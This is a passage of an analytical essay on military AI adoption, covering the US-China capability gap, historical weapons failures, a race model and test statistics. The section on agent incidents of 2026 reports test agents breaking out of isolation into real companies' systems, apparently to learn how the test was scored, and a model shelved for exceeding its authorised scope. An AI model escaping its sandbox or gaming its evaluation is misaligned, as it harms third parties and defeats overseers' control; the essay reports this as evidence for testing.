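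A lag can look larger or smaller depending on whether it is measured in months or index points. The four-month lag for open-weight models corresponded to eight points on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI also finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, and at that rate an eight-point gain takes almost seven months. Both figures can be right if the leaders gained points unusually fast in early 2026. In that case, the lag in months shows how recently the leaders had the followers' current score, but understates how long the followers may need to reach the leaders' current score.

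Press reports often use percentages instead. In April, Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cited a gap of 2.7% from Stanford University's annual AI report. In October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported that the best Chinese model was only 3% behind on one benchmark, down from 9% in May. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months as the United States tightened its controls on chips. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because when the leading models already answer most of a benchmark's questions, a follower can score within a few points of them and still be half a year behind on harder work.

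Most of this evidence is consistent with China being four to nine months behind during 2026, and none of it shows China ahead. For an armed force, that lag may matter less than the time it takes to get a model to its units. If the side with the better laboratories needs a year to clear a new model for its secret networks and the other side needs two months, the first side could have the older model in service. The US rule on adopting new models within 30 days of release is partly meant to prevent this.

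Hardware also limits which models units can use. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes a report by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models. One of the strongest Chinese open-weight models needs dozens of specialised chips in Mozilla's setup. The best open model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the leader on a widely used index. A ministry with a large data centre can run a model that needs dozens of chips, but a brigade headquarters with a poor connection may have to use the single-server model or something weaker.

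### What outsiders know about military use

There is much less public evidence on military use, even for the United States. Kane and Chaudhry report that during the 2026 campaign against Iran, US Central Command used the language model Claude, inside Palantir's targeting software, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That suggests heavy use by one command in one war, but it doesn't show how many of the targets were correct or how much staff officers had changed how they worked. Kane and Chaudhry add that the Department of Defense has not commented on the status of the priority projects whose first demonstrations it missed in July.

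The Defense Department may not know whether it is falling behind. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, argues that the department lacks standard benchmarks for AI safety, especially for open-ended uses. Without a common measure, it can't easily compare two of its own commands, let alone compare either with a Chinese one.

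Researchers studying China's military use of AI rely mostly on purchasing records. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a CSET report by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, examined 343 AI contracts from the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and its suppliers in 2020. It estimated that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, with purchases that included intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance and autonomous vehicles. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen PLA tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek's models. Contracts are evidence of purchases, and tenders only of an intention to buy, so neither shows whether units use the systems every day or would trust them in a war.

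Chinese defence experts have published worries much like those of their American counterparts. Sam Bresnick reviewed dozens of their journal articles for another CSET report, *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The writers complained of scarce military data, weak networks and sensors, and poor standards for testing. They also feared that an enemy could deceive AI systems, and that commanders would struggle to trust systems whose reasoning they could not follow. Some believed that China was falling behind.

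These articles are useful evidence that democracies are not alone in worrying about opaque AI. But they date from 2017 to 2022, before armed forces had much experience with large language models. Experts who describe a problem may also be seeking money to solve it, and their concern does not mean that the PLA delays a system until someone has addressed the problem.

There is a little indirect evidence on reorganisation. China has not fought a major war since 1979. Since about 2015, its military press has repeatedly used the slogan "five incapables" to criticise some officers as unable to judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy their forces or deal with surprises. An army with that problem might find it hard to rebuild its tactics around AI, but it might also be keener to try, since a machine that helps officers decide would seem to address three of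 the five failings. Outsiders can't tell from published material which of these is happening.

### One false gap and one real one

States have acted on worse evidence than this. In 1958, the year after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, American intelligence agencies judged that it could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. They knew that Soviet engineers could build such a missile, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning missiles out like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave higher estimates than the army and navy. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign for president.

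In September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The actual number was probably four, while the United States already had several dozen. By then Kennedy had expanded American missile programmes, and the build-up continued until the United States had 1,000 of its main type of land-based missile. The Soviet Union now faced a real missile gap, which was one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962.

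The analysts wrongly treated what the Soviet Union could build as a guide to what it had built. Anyone who treats a Chinese strategy document or a high benchmark score as evidence of what the PLA has in service makes the same mistake.

Feared gaps are sometimes real. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. He guessed correctly that the work had become secret, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme. The Americans were starting the project that produced the first atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union did not test one until 1949. Scientists in the United States meanwhile feared a German bomb, and the Allies learned only late in the war that Germany had given up on building one quickly.

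Flyorov had less evidence than the American missile analysts, but he reached the right answer, so thin evidence is a poor reason to dismiss a feared gap. It is better to spend more on finding out whether the gap is real, and to prefer responses that would make sense even if it isn't. The spy satellites were such a response, while the decision to build a thousand missiles was much harder to reverse.

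### How one side's haste hurries the other

The missile gap also shows how fearing a threat can create it. Something similar could happen with AI, because each side sees the other's announcements more clearly than its practice. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the American memorandum of June 2026, notes that states know little about how widely their competitors use military AI or how closely people supervise it, and predicts that faster adoption by one country will put pressure on others to catch up. The writers are civilian academics, so the commentary is not evidence of the PLA's plans, but it shows how an American order to move faster can look to academics in China.

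The same reasoning appears in the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' memo cites China's rapid adoption as a reason for the Department of Defense to move fast, but also warns that moving too fast could expose weaknesses an enemy could exploit. If both countries accept the first point and neglect the second, each can use the other's unfinished testing to justify skipping its own.

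Impressions of a new model often form before it has been tested. In June 2026, while officials in Washington were debating how to release two powerful American models, a Chinese company released GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) credited it with matching models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work. AISI later tested its hacking skills and found that it performed about as well as two older Anthropic models, Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Both judgements may be correct, since they concern different skills, but the more alarming one came first, during the debate.

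### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) models this problem mathematically as a race between several teams to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world.

Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score in the race is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

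A team gains 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gains 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team values a rival's safe win as much as its own, and when *e* is 1, it considers that win no better than a disaster.

Suppose first that the teams know nobody's capability, including their own. Taking slightly fewer precautions makes a team more likely to win, but also makes its victory more likely to end in disaster. These effects balance when every team chooses *s* = μ/(*ne*), where *n* is the number of teams (or *s* = 1, if the formula gives more than 1). With two bitter enemies and μ and *e* both at 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, so the race ends in disaster half the time. With five such teams, the chance of disaster rises to 80%, because a team benefits from its precautions only if it wins, which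 is less likely when there are more teams, while the advantage of taking fewer precautions stays the same. In the two-team race, halving the enmity raises the safety level to 1 and removes the danger.

Suppose instead that two bitter enemies learn each other's capabilities, say 0.7 and 0.6. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.2, and the follower could win by cutting its own safety to 0.3. The leader can't rule this out until its score reaches 0.6, which is what the follower would get with no precautions. So the leader cuts its safety to 0.1, the size of its lead, and the chance of disaster is 90%. A leader with a lead of 0.8 could choose a safety level of 0.8, but leads that large are rare. The average lead between two random capabilities is one third, so the average chance of disaster is about 67%, compared with 50% when neither side knew either capability.

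This result seems to conflict with the missile gap, where better knowledge would have calmed people down. The cases differ because teams in the model that know nothing about a rival assume it is typical, whereas American planners in 1958 assumed theirs was exceptional. Accurate information therefore reduces the danger when a race is imaginary, even though it increases the danger when a race is close.

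The race model's assumptions fit the fielding of military AI only loosely. In the model, there is one race and the winner keeps the prize permanently, but armed forces field systems year after year, and a state that loses an early round can recover. The teams choose their safety level once and can't make agreements or inspect one another, which real states sometimes do. Most importantly, a disaster in the model hurts all the teams equally. If the commander's ranking model fails, her own side suffers most, so she has a selfish reason to test it that the racing teams lack. The race model fits better where the effects of a failure spread, as when a false warning leads two nuclear powers to put their forces on alert.

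### The dispute over the term "arms race"

Many people describe competition over AI as an arms race, but others think the term is misleading. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre reserved it for rivals whose military spending or arsenals grow abnormally fast in response to each other, and judged that spending on military AI was nowhere near that level. He also argued that AI is a general technology rather than a weapon, and that much of the competition is between companies. Military spending has grown since he wrote, which weakens the first objection but not the second. Scharre still worried that, even without an arms race in this sense, competition would lead states to cut short their testing.

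In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh worried more about the effects of describing AI development as a race. Officials who believe they are in a race may neglect precautions and distrust offers to cooperate even if their rival is not racing, which is roughly what happened with the missile gap.

Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* makes a similar criticism of American debates in 2026. She asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would let the United States slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. American models stayed ahead, but people kept finding other reasons to think China was winning. One was China's huge electricity supply, although electricity is of little use for training AI without advanced chips. Another was the return of Chinese researchers from America, although 87 of a group of 100 who worked in America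 in 2019 were still there in 2025. Without an agreed number, she argues, people can use "get ahead first" to object to any limit at any time.

Qian writes about the pace of frontier development and treats the spread of AI through a country as a separate contest that people wrongly mix into it. A defence organisation can't set that contest aside so easily. It could have the better model and still lose to a force that uses a worse one well, as the French lost despite having better tanks. Her question also applies to how forces use AI and reorganise around it, but it is harder to answer there because nobody has published even a rough figure for the lead.

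## The argument for testing, explanation and control before deployment

A force that hurries to close a gap can end up weaker if the new system fails once troops depend on it. People who want evidence before use usually rely on four premises:

1. A system that nobody understands can fail in ways its users do not expect.
2. In national security, such failures can be severe and irreversible, and every copy of the system can repeat them.
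3. Adversaries will look for these failures and try to cause them.
4. Testers can find or contain many of them more cheaply before fielding than after it.

The argument's conclusion is that a force should have evidence about a system, and the means to control it, before using it. This depends most on premise 4. If finding a fault in a trial were as damaging as finding it in a war, a force would gain nothing by looking early. Someone can accept all four premises and still field a system early because they think a rival's lead is more dangerous than the system's faults.

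Testing checks for likely failures, explanation helps people predict failures they have not tested for, and controls limit the harm from failures that nobody predicted. The daily sample from the bottom of the commander's list is one such control. Strong controls can make up for a weak explanation, but only when there is time to correct a mistake.

### Why superiority may not bring security

Richard Danzig's *Technology Roulette* (2018) gives the fullest account of how a state endangers itself by hurrying. Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, published it with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington. He accepts that the United States has good reasons to want better technology than its rivals. But judging by nuclear weapons, aviation and digital networks, he expects complex, opaque and novel technologies that interact with one another to produce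 accidents, sabotage and effects that nobody designed. He thinks the American national security establishment will sometimes lose control of what it creates.

Danzig argues that superiority, usually defended as a way to deter enemies, cannot prevent accidents, because deterrence works by discouraging people from attacking. Superiority also does not last, because other countries soon acquire the new technology, often with less money for safety and lower standards. Each American advance therefore adds to the number of dangerous systems in the world, including many that Americans cannot inspect. A computer virus that another country releases by accident could do as much harm in the United States as one made there.

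Danzig sees no way to eliminate these risks or even stop them growing, and he thinks keeping "humans in the loop" brings little benefit and will bring less. Rather than wait, he wants the forces to plan more for accidents, design systems whose failures do less damage, and work with opponents on reporting systems, shared controls and treaties. His remark about design is the best support for premise 4. Like Collingridge, he thinks control becomes very costly once people depend on a technology, and he offers the insecurity of digital networks as proof.

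He also says that nobody can reliably estimate the risks, which makes it hard to show that they outweigh the risk of falling behind. Paul Scharre nevertheless made that claim a year later in Foreign Affairs. CNAS (2019) summarised his essay as saying that the real danger for each country was a general rush to field unsafe AI, rather than falling behind. Military history offers some evidence about one side of this comparison, the danger of relying on weapons that nobody has properly tested.

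### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the US Navy's standard submarine torpedo when the country entered the Second World War in December 1941. Its exploder could set off the warhead either when it sensed a ship's magnetic field as the torpedo passed under the keel, where an explosion does the most damage, or when the torpedo struck the hull.

On 26 May 1926, off Newport, Rhode Island, the Navy fired two torpedoes with early versions of the magnetic exploder at the hulk of an old submarine. One blew the hulk in two, and the other passed underneath without exploding. According to WW2DB's *Mark XIV Torpedo file photo*, the Navy did not test a magnetic exploder live again before the war. In its other tests, it used practice warheads with an upward-looking camera in place of the magnetic sensor. The torpedoes passed under the target ships as intended, and the Naval History and Heritage Command's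 *H-008-3* records that the Navy counted these tests as successes. The tests did not show whether the torpedoes would explode under a ship.

In December 1941 the submarine *Sargo* fired 13 torpedoes and hit nothing, as Invention & Technology's *Hit Or Miss* recounts. Other crews did almost as badly. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who had just taken command of the submarines based in Australia, had his crews fire torpedoes through a large fishing net. The holes showed that the torpedoes ran about ten feet deeper than set. By then American submarines in the Pacific had fired more than 800 torpedoes, a year's production.

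The faults also hid one another. The magnetic exploder should have set off a torpedo under the keel even if it ran too deep, so a failed attack could mean a depth fault, a magnetic fault or bad aim. The Naval Submarine League explains that the failing magnetic exploder masked both of the other defects and prolonged the search for solutions. When crews switched it off to stop premature explosions, they found that many torpedoes also failed to explode when they hit a ship. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, dates the official admission of the depth fault to August 1942, the order to disable the magnetic exploder to June 1943, and the repair of the contact exploder to September 1943, 21 months into the war.

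Defense Media Network reports that American submarines in the Pacific fired 1,442 torpedoes in 1942 and claimed to have sunk 211 ships. Japanese records later showed 109 sinkings, or about one for every 13 torpedoes fired. Crews also missed, so nobody can say how many more ships they would have sunk with working torpedoes.

The case counts against the idea that operational use is the best way to find a weapon's faults, because a test with a fishing net settled a question that six months of combat had left open. Crews often could not tell what their torpedoes had done, which is partly why they claimed almost twice as many sinkings as they achieved. Many captains left port with the magnetic exploder switched on, as ordered, but switched it off once they were out of sight of land, so their results were not reliable evidence of how it performed. Some senior ordnance officers blamed the crews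 for every fault and, according to the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal*, treated "dud" as a captain's excuse.

The Mark 14 is weaker evidence for premise 1, because it was not opaque. Its engineers knew how every part should work, and it still failed, so even a good explanation of a design does not replace testing it. Haste was not to blame either, since the Navy had 15 years of peace in which to run more live tests.

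### The Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that uses radars and computers to track missiles and aircraft and guide interceptors to them. At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.

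The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several contributory causes. The classification rules covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent fitted them. The aircraft did not answer the friend-or-foe signal, most likely because its equipment had lost power without warning the crew. The Patriot battery had not loaded a second set of identification codes, and its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. If the soldiers had held their fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed, but they had been trained to engage early and trust the system. The ministry says they had about a minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a US Army study of how people work with the system, puts it at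 less than ten seconds.

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, after the computer had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

Yet the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence department, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they protected, and almost certainly destroyed them. The board's account of the friendly-fire incidents also shows how a rare fault can do harm when many units share it. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units, which gave the system millions of chances to mistake a friend for an enemy. A fault that appears once in a million observations would be very hard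 to detect in a trial, but could still kill several aircrews in a month.

The faults in this case were visible beforehand. The identification equipment had performed poorly in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Hawley reports that the computer had misclassified aircraft in operational tests, but that the crews' training never covered this. The developers assumed that soldiers would catch the computer's mistakes, and nobody tested whether they could.

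In a 2006 test of revised software, Hawley's team again saw far too many simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft. The request to release the software mostly ignored the problems with crews and training. More testing would not have fixed this, because nobody with the power to hold the system back was acting on the results.

### Which failures more testing would have caught

| Fault | What people had before the war | Would more testing have caught it? |
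|---|---|---|
| Mark 14 ran too deep | Tests with practice warheads | Yes, a net was enough |
| Mark 14 did not explode on contact | Tests with practice warheads | Yes, with a few dozen live shots |
| Mark 14's magnetic exploder failed | One failure in two live shots | Probably, although magnetic fields differ between seas |
| Patriot misclassified aircraft | Test results that showed the fault | Testers had already caught it |
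| Patriot crews did not correct the computer | An untested assumption that they would | Yes, with realistic crews and air traffic |
| Nearby Patriot radars produced false missile tracks | No clear warning | Perhaps, in a large exercise |
| Tornado's identification equipment failed silently | A normal check before take-off | Probably, by cutting its power on the ground |

Most of these answers support premise 4. Testing fifty live torpedoes would have used a sixteenth as many as the Navy's crews fired before Lockwood's test. But people study these two weapons because they went wrong. Many weapons that had little testing must have worked well enough, and nobody holds inquiries into those. The cases show that skipping tests can have very serious consequences, but not how often it does.

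Neither case supports premise 3, because no enemy caused or exploited the faults. For AI, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the general-purpose models in military use give an enemy new ways to attack, because they are not properly separated from the commercial models. They cite the US Navy's chief information officer, who warned that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and are not recommended for operational use. An enemy can study the commercial version of a model whether or not the military has deployed its own. Delaying deployment therefore helps only if the defenders use the time to search for vulnerabilities harder than the enemy does.

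### The agent incidents of 2026

AI developers have since disclosed failures that fit premise 1 more closely. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although the test should have kept them isolated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April.

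In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its operators had authorised. Testing worked here as it should under premise 4, because the developer found the fault before customers could depend on the model.

The break-ins complicate that premise, because the tests did the damage. A trial can expose faults with little harm only if the organisers can confine it. For a torpedo, they needed an empty stretch of water, but for agents that can reach other people's computers, they have to show that their controls work before the trial begins. None of these agents was a fielded military system. The disclosures are too few to establish how often such failures happen, but they show that developers did not foresee these failures despite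 having strong reasons to prevent them.

### Soldiers are hard to explain too

Critics of the argument point out that armed forces already depend on things nobody fully understands. An experienced analyst may find a launcher and be unable to explain how they recognised it, and soldiers sometimes fire on their own side even when no computer is involved. If a model makes fewer mistakes than the analysts, the critics see no reason to hold it to a higher standard.

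Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a measure of acceptable risk. They argue that AI systems fail in unpredictably different ways from humans, so engineers should judge them as they judge other machines that can kill people.

This argument has some merit, because two systems with the same average can fail very differently. Suppose an analyst misses 10 launchers in 100 and the model misses 4. If two analysts read every image and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss only 1 launcher in 100. Two copies of the model will still miss 4, because they miss the same ones. Real analysts share some blind spots, so the true difference would be smaller. An enemy who discovers one of the model's blind spots can also exploit it along the whole border on the same night.

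But it seems wrong to ignore human performance altogether. If the commander rejects the model, people will do the searching, and she would be accepting their mistakes instead. She should compare how the model and people fail, as well as how often.

### Lives lost by waiting

Delaying deployment can also lead to deaths. If the US Army had withheld every Patriot battery in 2003 until it had fixed the identification faults, coalition forces would have had no defence against the nine ballistic missiles that flew towards them. With Patriot in use, those missiles killed no one, but Patriot's mistakes killed three airmen. On those figures, using Patriot was probably right. How to weigh such losses in general is a separate problem.

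Defenders of precaution can reply that the Army had options other than using Patriot as it was or leaving it at home. It could have narrowed the classification rules to the missiles Iraq was known to have, as the British inquiry thought it should have. It could also have given returning aircraft safe corridors and made sure that every battery had its codes. Because these steps would have taken little time and left the defence against ballistic missiles largely intact, the Patriot case supports control more strongly than it supports delay.

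This reply does not work for every system. The Defense Science Board wanted soldiers to have more control over firing, but noted that heavy missile attacks would require Patriot's largely automatic design. Danzig's doubts about humans in the loop also apply here, because a person with ten seconds and a misleading screen can correct very little.

### Faults that appear only in use

Some faults escape any reasonable test. In February 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A timing error had grown while the battery's computer ran for a long period without a restart. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, reports that specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the computer for so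 long. A longer test would have shown the error growing, but only use in the field could show that soldiers ran the computer for that long.

*Machine Failing* accepts that even users cannot anticipate every situation, and it traces the false missile tracks in the F/A-18 shootdown to an interaction that developers would have struggled to discover. It blames many other accidents on the way armed forces usually acquire systems: they write the requirements, a contractor builds the system, and soldiers try it near the end, when changing the basic design costs too much. It cites a study of military aviation mishaps which found that developers make 70 to 90% of the decisions that affect safety at the concept stage.

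The destroyer USS *John S. McCain* had touch-screen steering that its crew found confusing. In 2017 the ship turned into the path of an oil tanker, and ten sailors died. The Navy surveyed crews about the controls only after the collision, and found that they overwhelmingly preferred physical throttles. The designers could have learned this years earlier by testing a mock-up with a few dozen sailors.

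*Machine Failing* recommends building software in short cycles, with users trying each version. Kessel Run, the US Air Force's own software unit, worked this way on the tool that scheduled flights during the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. The airlift carried more than 120,000 people and soon required more missions than the tool could handle, so engineers repaired outages as they happened. This is one success against three accidents, and a flight planner that stops working does less harm than a missile battery that fires at the wrong aircraft. Still, the case suggests that a single large test just before fielding is a poor way to apply premise 4. By then the design is expensive to change, and the test still can't show how people will use the system.

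### Who decides how safe is safe enough

Requiring evidence before deployment means little until someone decides how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and some AI safety organisations of taking over that decision through what they call "safety revisionism". They contrast this with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the first atomic bombs who later helped to found the study of technological risk. Starr proposed that nuclear power should expose the public to no more risk than people accept in everyday life, which he put at about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought that in a democracy experts should measure a risk and society's decision-makers should judge whether it is acceptable.

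Engineers turn such judgements into numerical limits. A device at the lowest standard safety level may fail 1 to 10% of the times it is needed, and one at the highest level no more than 0.01%. If the commander relied on her model as a safeguard against surprise attack, its 4 misses in 100 would put it at the lowest level.

Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI developers have kept the terms of this tradition but changed what they mean. In engineering, a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable harm in a particular use. AI developers often use "safety" to mean that a model follows human intentions or lacks dangerous abilities. A safety case used to be an argument that a system met a limit somebody else had set, but Google DeepMind's framework uses safety cases to help set its targets. An official who hears that a model has a safety case may wrongly assume that it has met the old standard.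 Khlaaf and Myers West believe that fear of China is driving this change, and that the change will weaken American forces against China by leaving them with less dependable systems.

Supporters of faster adoption tend to see such demands as a distraction. Vice President JD Vance said in 2025 that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building things such as reliable power plants. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that power plants are reliable because of safety engineering.

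Vance's side has two better answers. Armed forces at war accept risks that no civilian regulator would allow, so a limit for nuclear power is a doubtful guide to the right limit for a weapon. A general-purpose model also has no single function whose failures anyone could count. The commander can avoid the second problem by setting a limit for one use, such as how many launchers the model may miss in winter, which is close to what Khlaaf and Myers West recommend.

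They are less convincing when they dismiss worries about models acting on their own as speculative. Models did so in the 2026 incidents, and a test of how often a model misses launchers would not have revealed the problem. A defence organisation that uses agents needs to test for both kinds of failure. It also needs someone who will act on the results, since the US Army fielded Patriot under the older standards with a fault that its own testers had found.

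## What testing can and cannot show

If the commander does set a limit on how often her model may fail, she needs to know how many trials would show that the model stays below it. She can calculate that number exactly if the trials are independent, if they are run under the conditions in which her analysts will use the model, and if nobody changes the model afterwards. All three are hard to guarantee with AI systems.

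### How many trials a claim needs

Call the failure rate that testers want to rule out *p*. A system that fails at that rate passes a single trial with probability 1 − *p*, and passes *n* independent trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, testers need enough trials that such a system would get through all of them no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

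*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so the answer is roughly 3/*p*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4,740 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 47,400 |

At their highest standard safety level, engineers allow a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000. Testers have to decide beforehand whether the test will allow any failures. If they plan for none and extend the test whenever one occurs, they will clear bad systems more often than 1 time in 20.

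The 95% means that a system failing at the rate in the first column would pass the test at most 1 time in 20, so an organisation that tests 20 such systems should expect to clear about one. It doesn't mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough.

The commander's summer result of 96 out of 100 is just above her target of 95%, but it is weak evidence that the model meets that target. A model that misses almost 9% of launchers would score at least that well about 1 time in 20, so her trial can't rule out a miss rate that high. If the model kept missing 4 in 100, she would need more than 1,300 launcher images to support her claim. The US Navy fired only two live shots with its magnetic exploder in 1926. Even if both had worked, they would have ruled out only failure rates above about 78%.

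The formula treats each trial as a pass or a failure and uses no other knowledge of the system. Engineers can calculate a bridge's strength without driving 30,000 lorries across it, but the ranking model's makers have no comparable way to calculate its reliability.

### Conditions that differ from the test

A failure rate is an average over a particular mix of conditions. Suppose the model misses 1% of launchers on clear ground and 40% in snow. It will do very well in a summer trial, but if snow covers the ground in 30% of winter images, it will miss almost 13% of launchers that winter. Engineers call it a distribution shift when the conditions of use differ from those of training or testing. More summer trials would not reveal this problem, because they would only make the estimate of the summer failure rate more precise.

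The commander could test each condition separately, but five kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and three satellites make 60 combinations, and ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100 in each would take almost 18,000 trials without a failure. She would also have to think of the conditions beforehand. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of their study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), treats it as certain that models in service will encounter conditions missing from their training data and behave in unexpected ways. The next chapter, *Evolution of Test and Evaluation in Future AI-Based DAF Systems* (2023), adds that noisy or corrupted data affect every sensing system, but that AI models often fail on such data in brittle ways that are hard to predict.

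An adversary causes a worse problem because he chooses the inputs. Suppose one camouflage pattern in a million makes the model miss a launcher. A test with 30,000 random patterns has about a 3% chance of including one. But if the adversary finds such a pattern, he can paint it on every launcher, and a model with an almost perfect test record will miss nearly all of them.

Red teams, testers who play the enemy, can look for such patterns directly. The commander learns something important if they find one, but if they find none, she learns only that this team failed with the time and skill it had. She cannot calculate a failure rate from that. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney (2026), a US Navy officer, warns that US forces could field systems that perform well but are still easy to attack, because security work and operational testing are done separately. He wants red-teaming to be a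 compulsory stage in testing every AI model. He also cites the US standards institute NIST, which concedes that attacks on AI currently outnumber and overpower the defences.

### Trials that repeat one another

A test on 300 images of launchers may amount to fewer than 300 independent trials, because the images may show 30 launchers, each photographed ten times. If the model fails on one picture of a launcher, it will probably fail on others of the same vehicle, because the shadow or netting that caused the error is still there.

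Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of trials in each group and *r* is the correlation between results within a group. With ten pictures of each launcher and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so 300 images provide about as much evidence as 55 independent ones. A test with no failures would then rule out failure rates above roughly 5%, instead of 1%.

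Language models are also harder to test because they can give different answers to the same question. Many other models don't vary in this way, and the National Academies point out that a trained network usually gives the same output whenever it receives exactly the same input. But Richard and colleagues cite experiments in which language models varied substantially between runs, even at settings that users expected to make them repeatable. A model that gets a question wrong one time in five will still answer it correctly five times in a row about a third of the time. Average scores can also hide this variation, because a model can get the same score on a set of questions each week while getting different ones wrong.

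Testers therefore have to repeat each question and also vary the questions, because neither kind of trial can replace the other. Asking one question 300 times shows how consistently the model answers it, but almost nothing about how the model will answer a different question.

### A new model every 30 days

American policy now calls for the newest models within 30 days of their public release. Suppose a headquarters replaces its model every 30 days and none of the evidence about the old model applies to the new one. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 each time, its testers would need 29,956 trials without a failure, or about 1,000 a day for 30 days, and they would finish on the day the model was replaced. To finish within ten days, they would need about 3,000 trials a day.

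A computer can run 1,000 images through a vision model very quickly, provided that somebody has already collected and labelled them. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone video, had suppliers' models tested on images that the suppliers had never seen. According to the National Academies, one developer's test system cut the time to evaluate a model from months to hours.

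Testing is much harder when a trial needs an aircraft or an expert. If a planning agent takes part in 1,000 exercises a day and an officer needs an hour to judge each plan, the headquarters needs 125 officers working eight-hour days. CNAS (2025) suggests making physical trials more efficient by adapting test safety rules to uncrewed systems, since a crash would not kill a pilot.

Courtney reports that the American services routinely take three to six months or longer to give software security clearance for their networks. At that pace, a model replaced every 30 days would be at least two versions out of date before anyone could use it.

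### What carries over to a new version

Test images, simulators and lists of known weaknesses remain useful when a model changes. The count of clean trials is much weaker evidence about the new version, because those trials tested the old one. Several speakers told the National Academies that a model's performance could change significantly with every update, and the Academies say that testers must check a retrained model for faults that the old one did not have.

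Comparing the new version with the old one can keep much of the old test evidence useful. Whenever the new version gets something wrong, either the old version got it wrong too or the two versions gave different answers. The new version's failure rate therefore can't exceed the old version's failure rate plus the rate at which they disagree. Suppose the old version passed all 29,956 trials, and both versions then give the same answer on another 29,956 images from the same conditions. We can then be 90% confident that the new version's failure rate is below about 2 in 10,000. The confidence drops from 95% because either of the two estimates could be wrong.

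Comparing two versions of a system on a second set of images takes less work than starting again, because nobody has to label those images. The versions will rarely agree on every image, but analysts need to check only the ones where they differ, perhaps 300 out of 30,000. The method works less well for a system that writes reports, since two good reports can use entirely different words.

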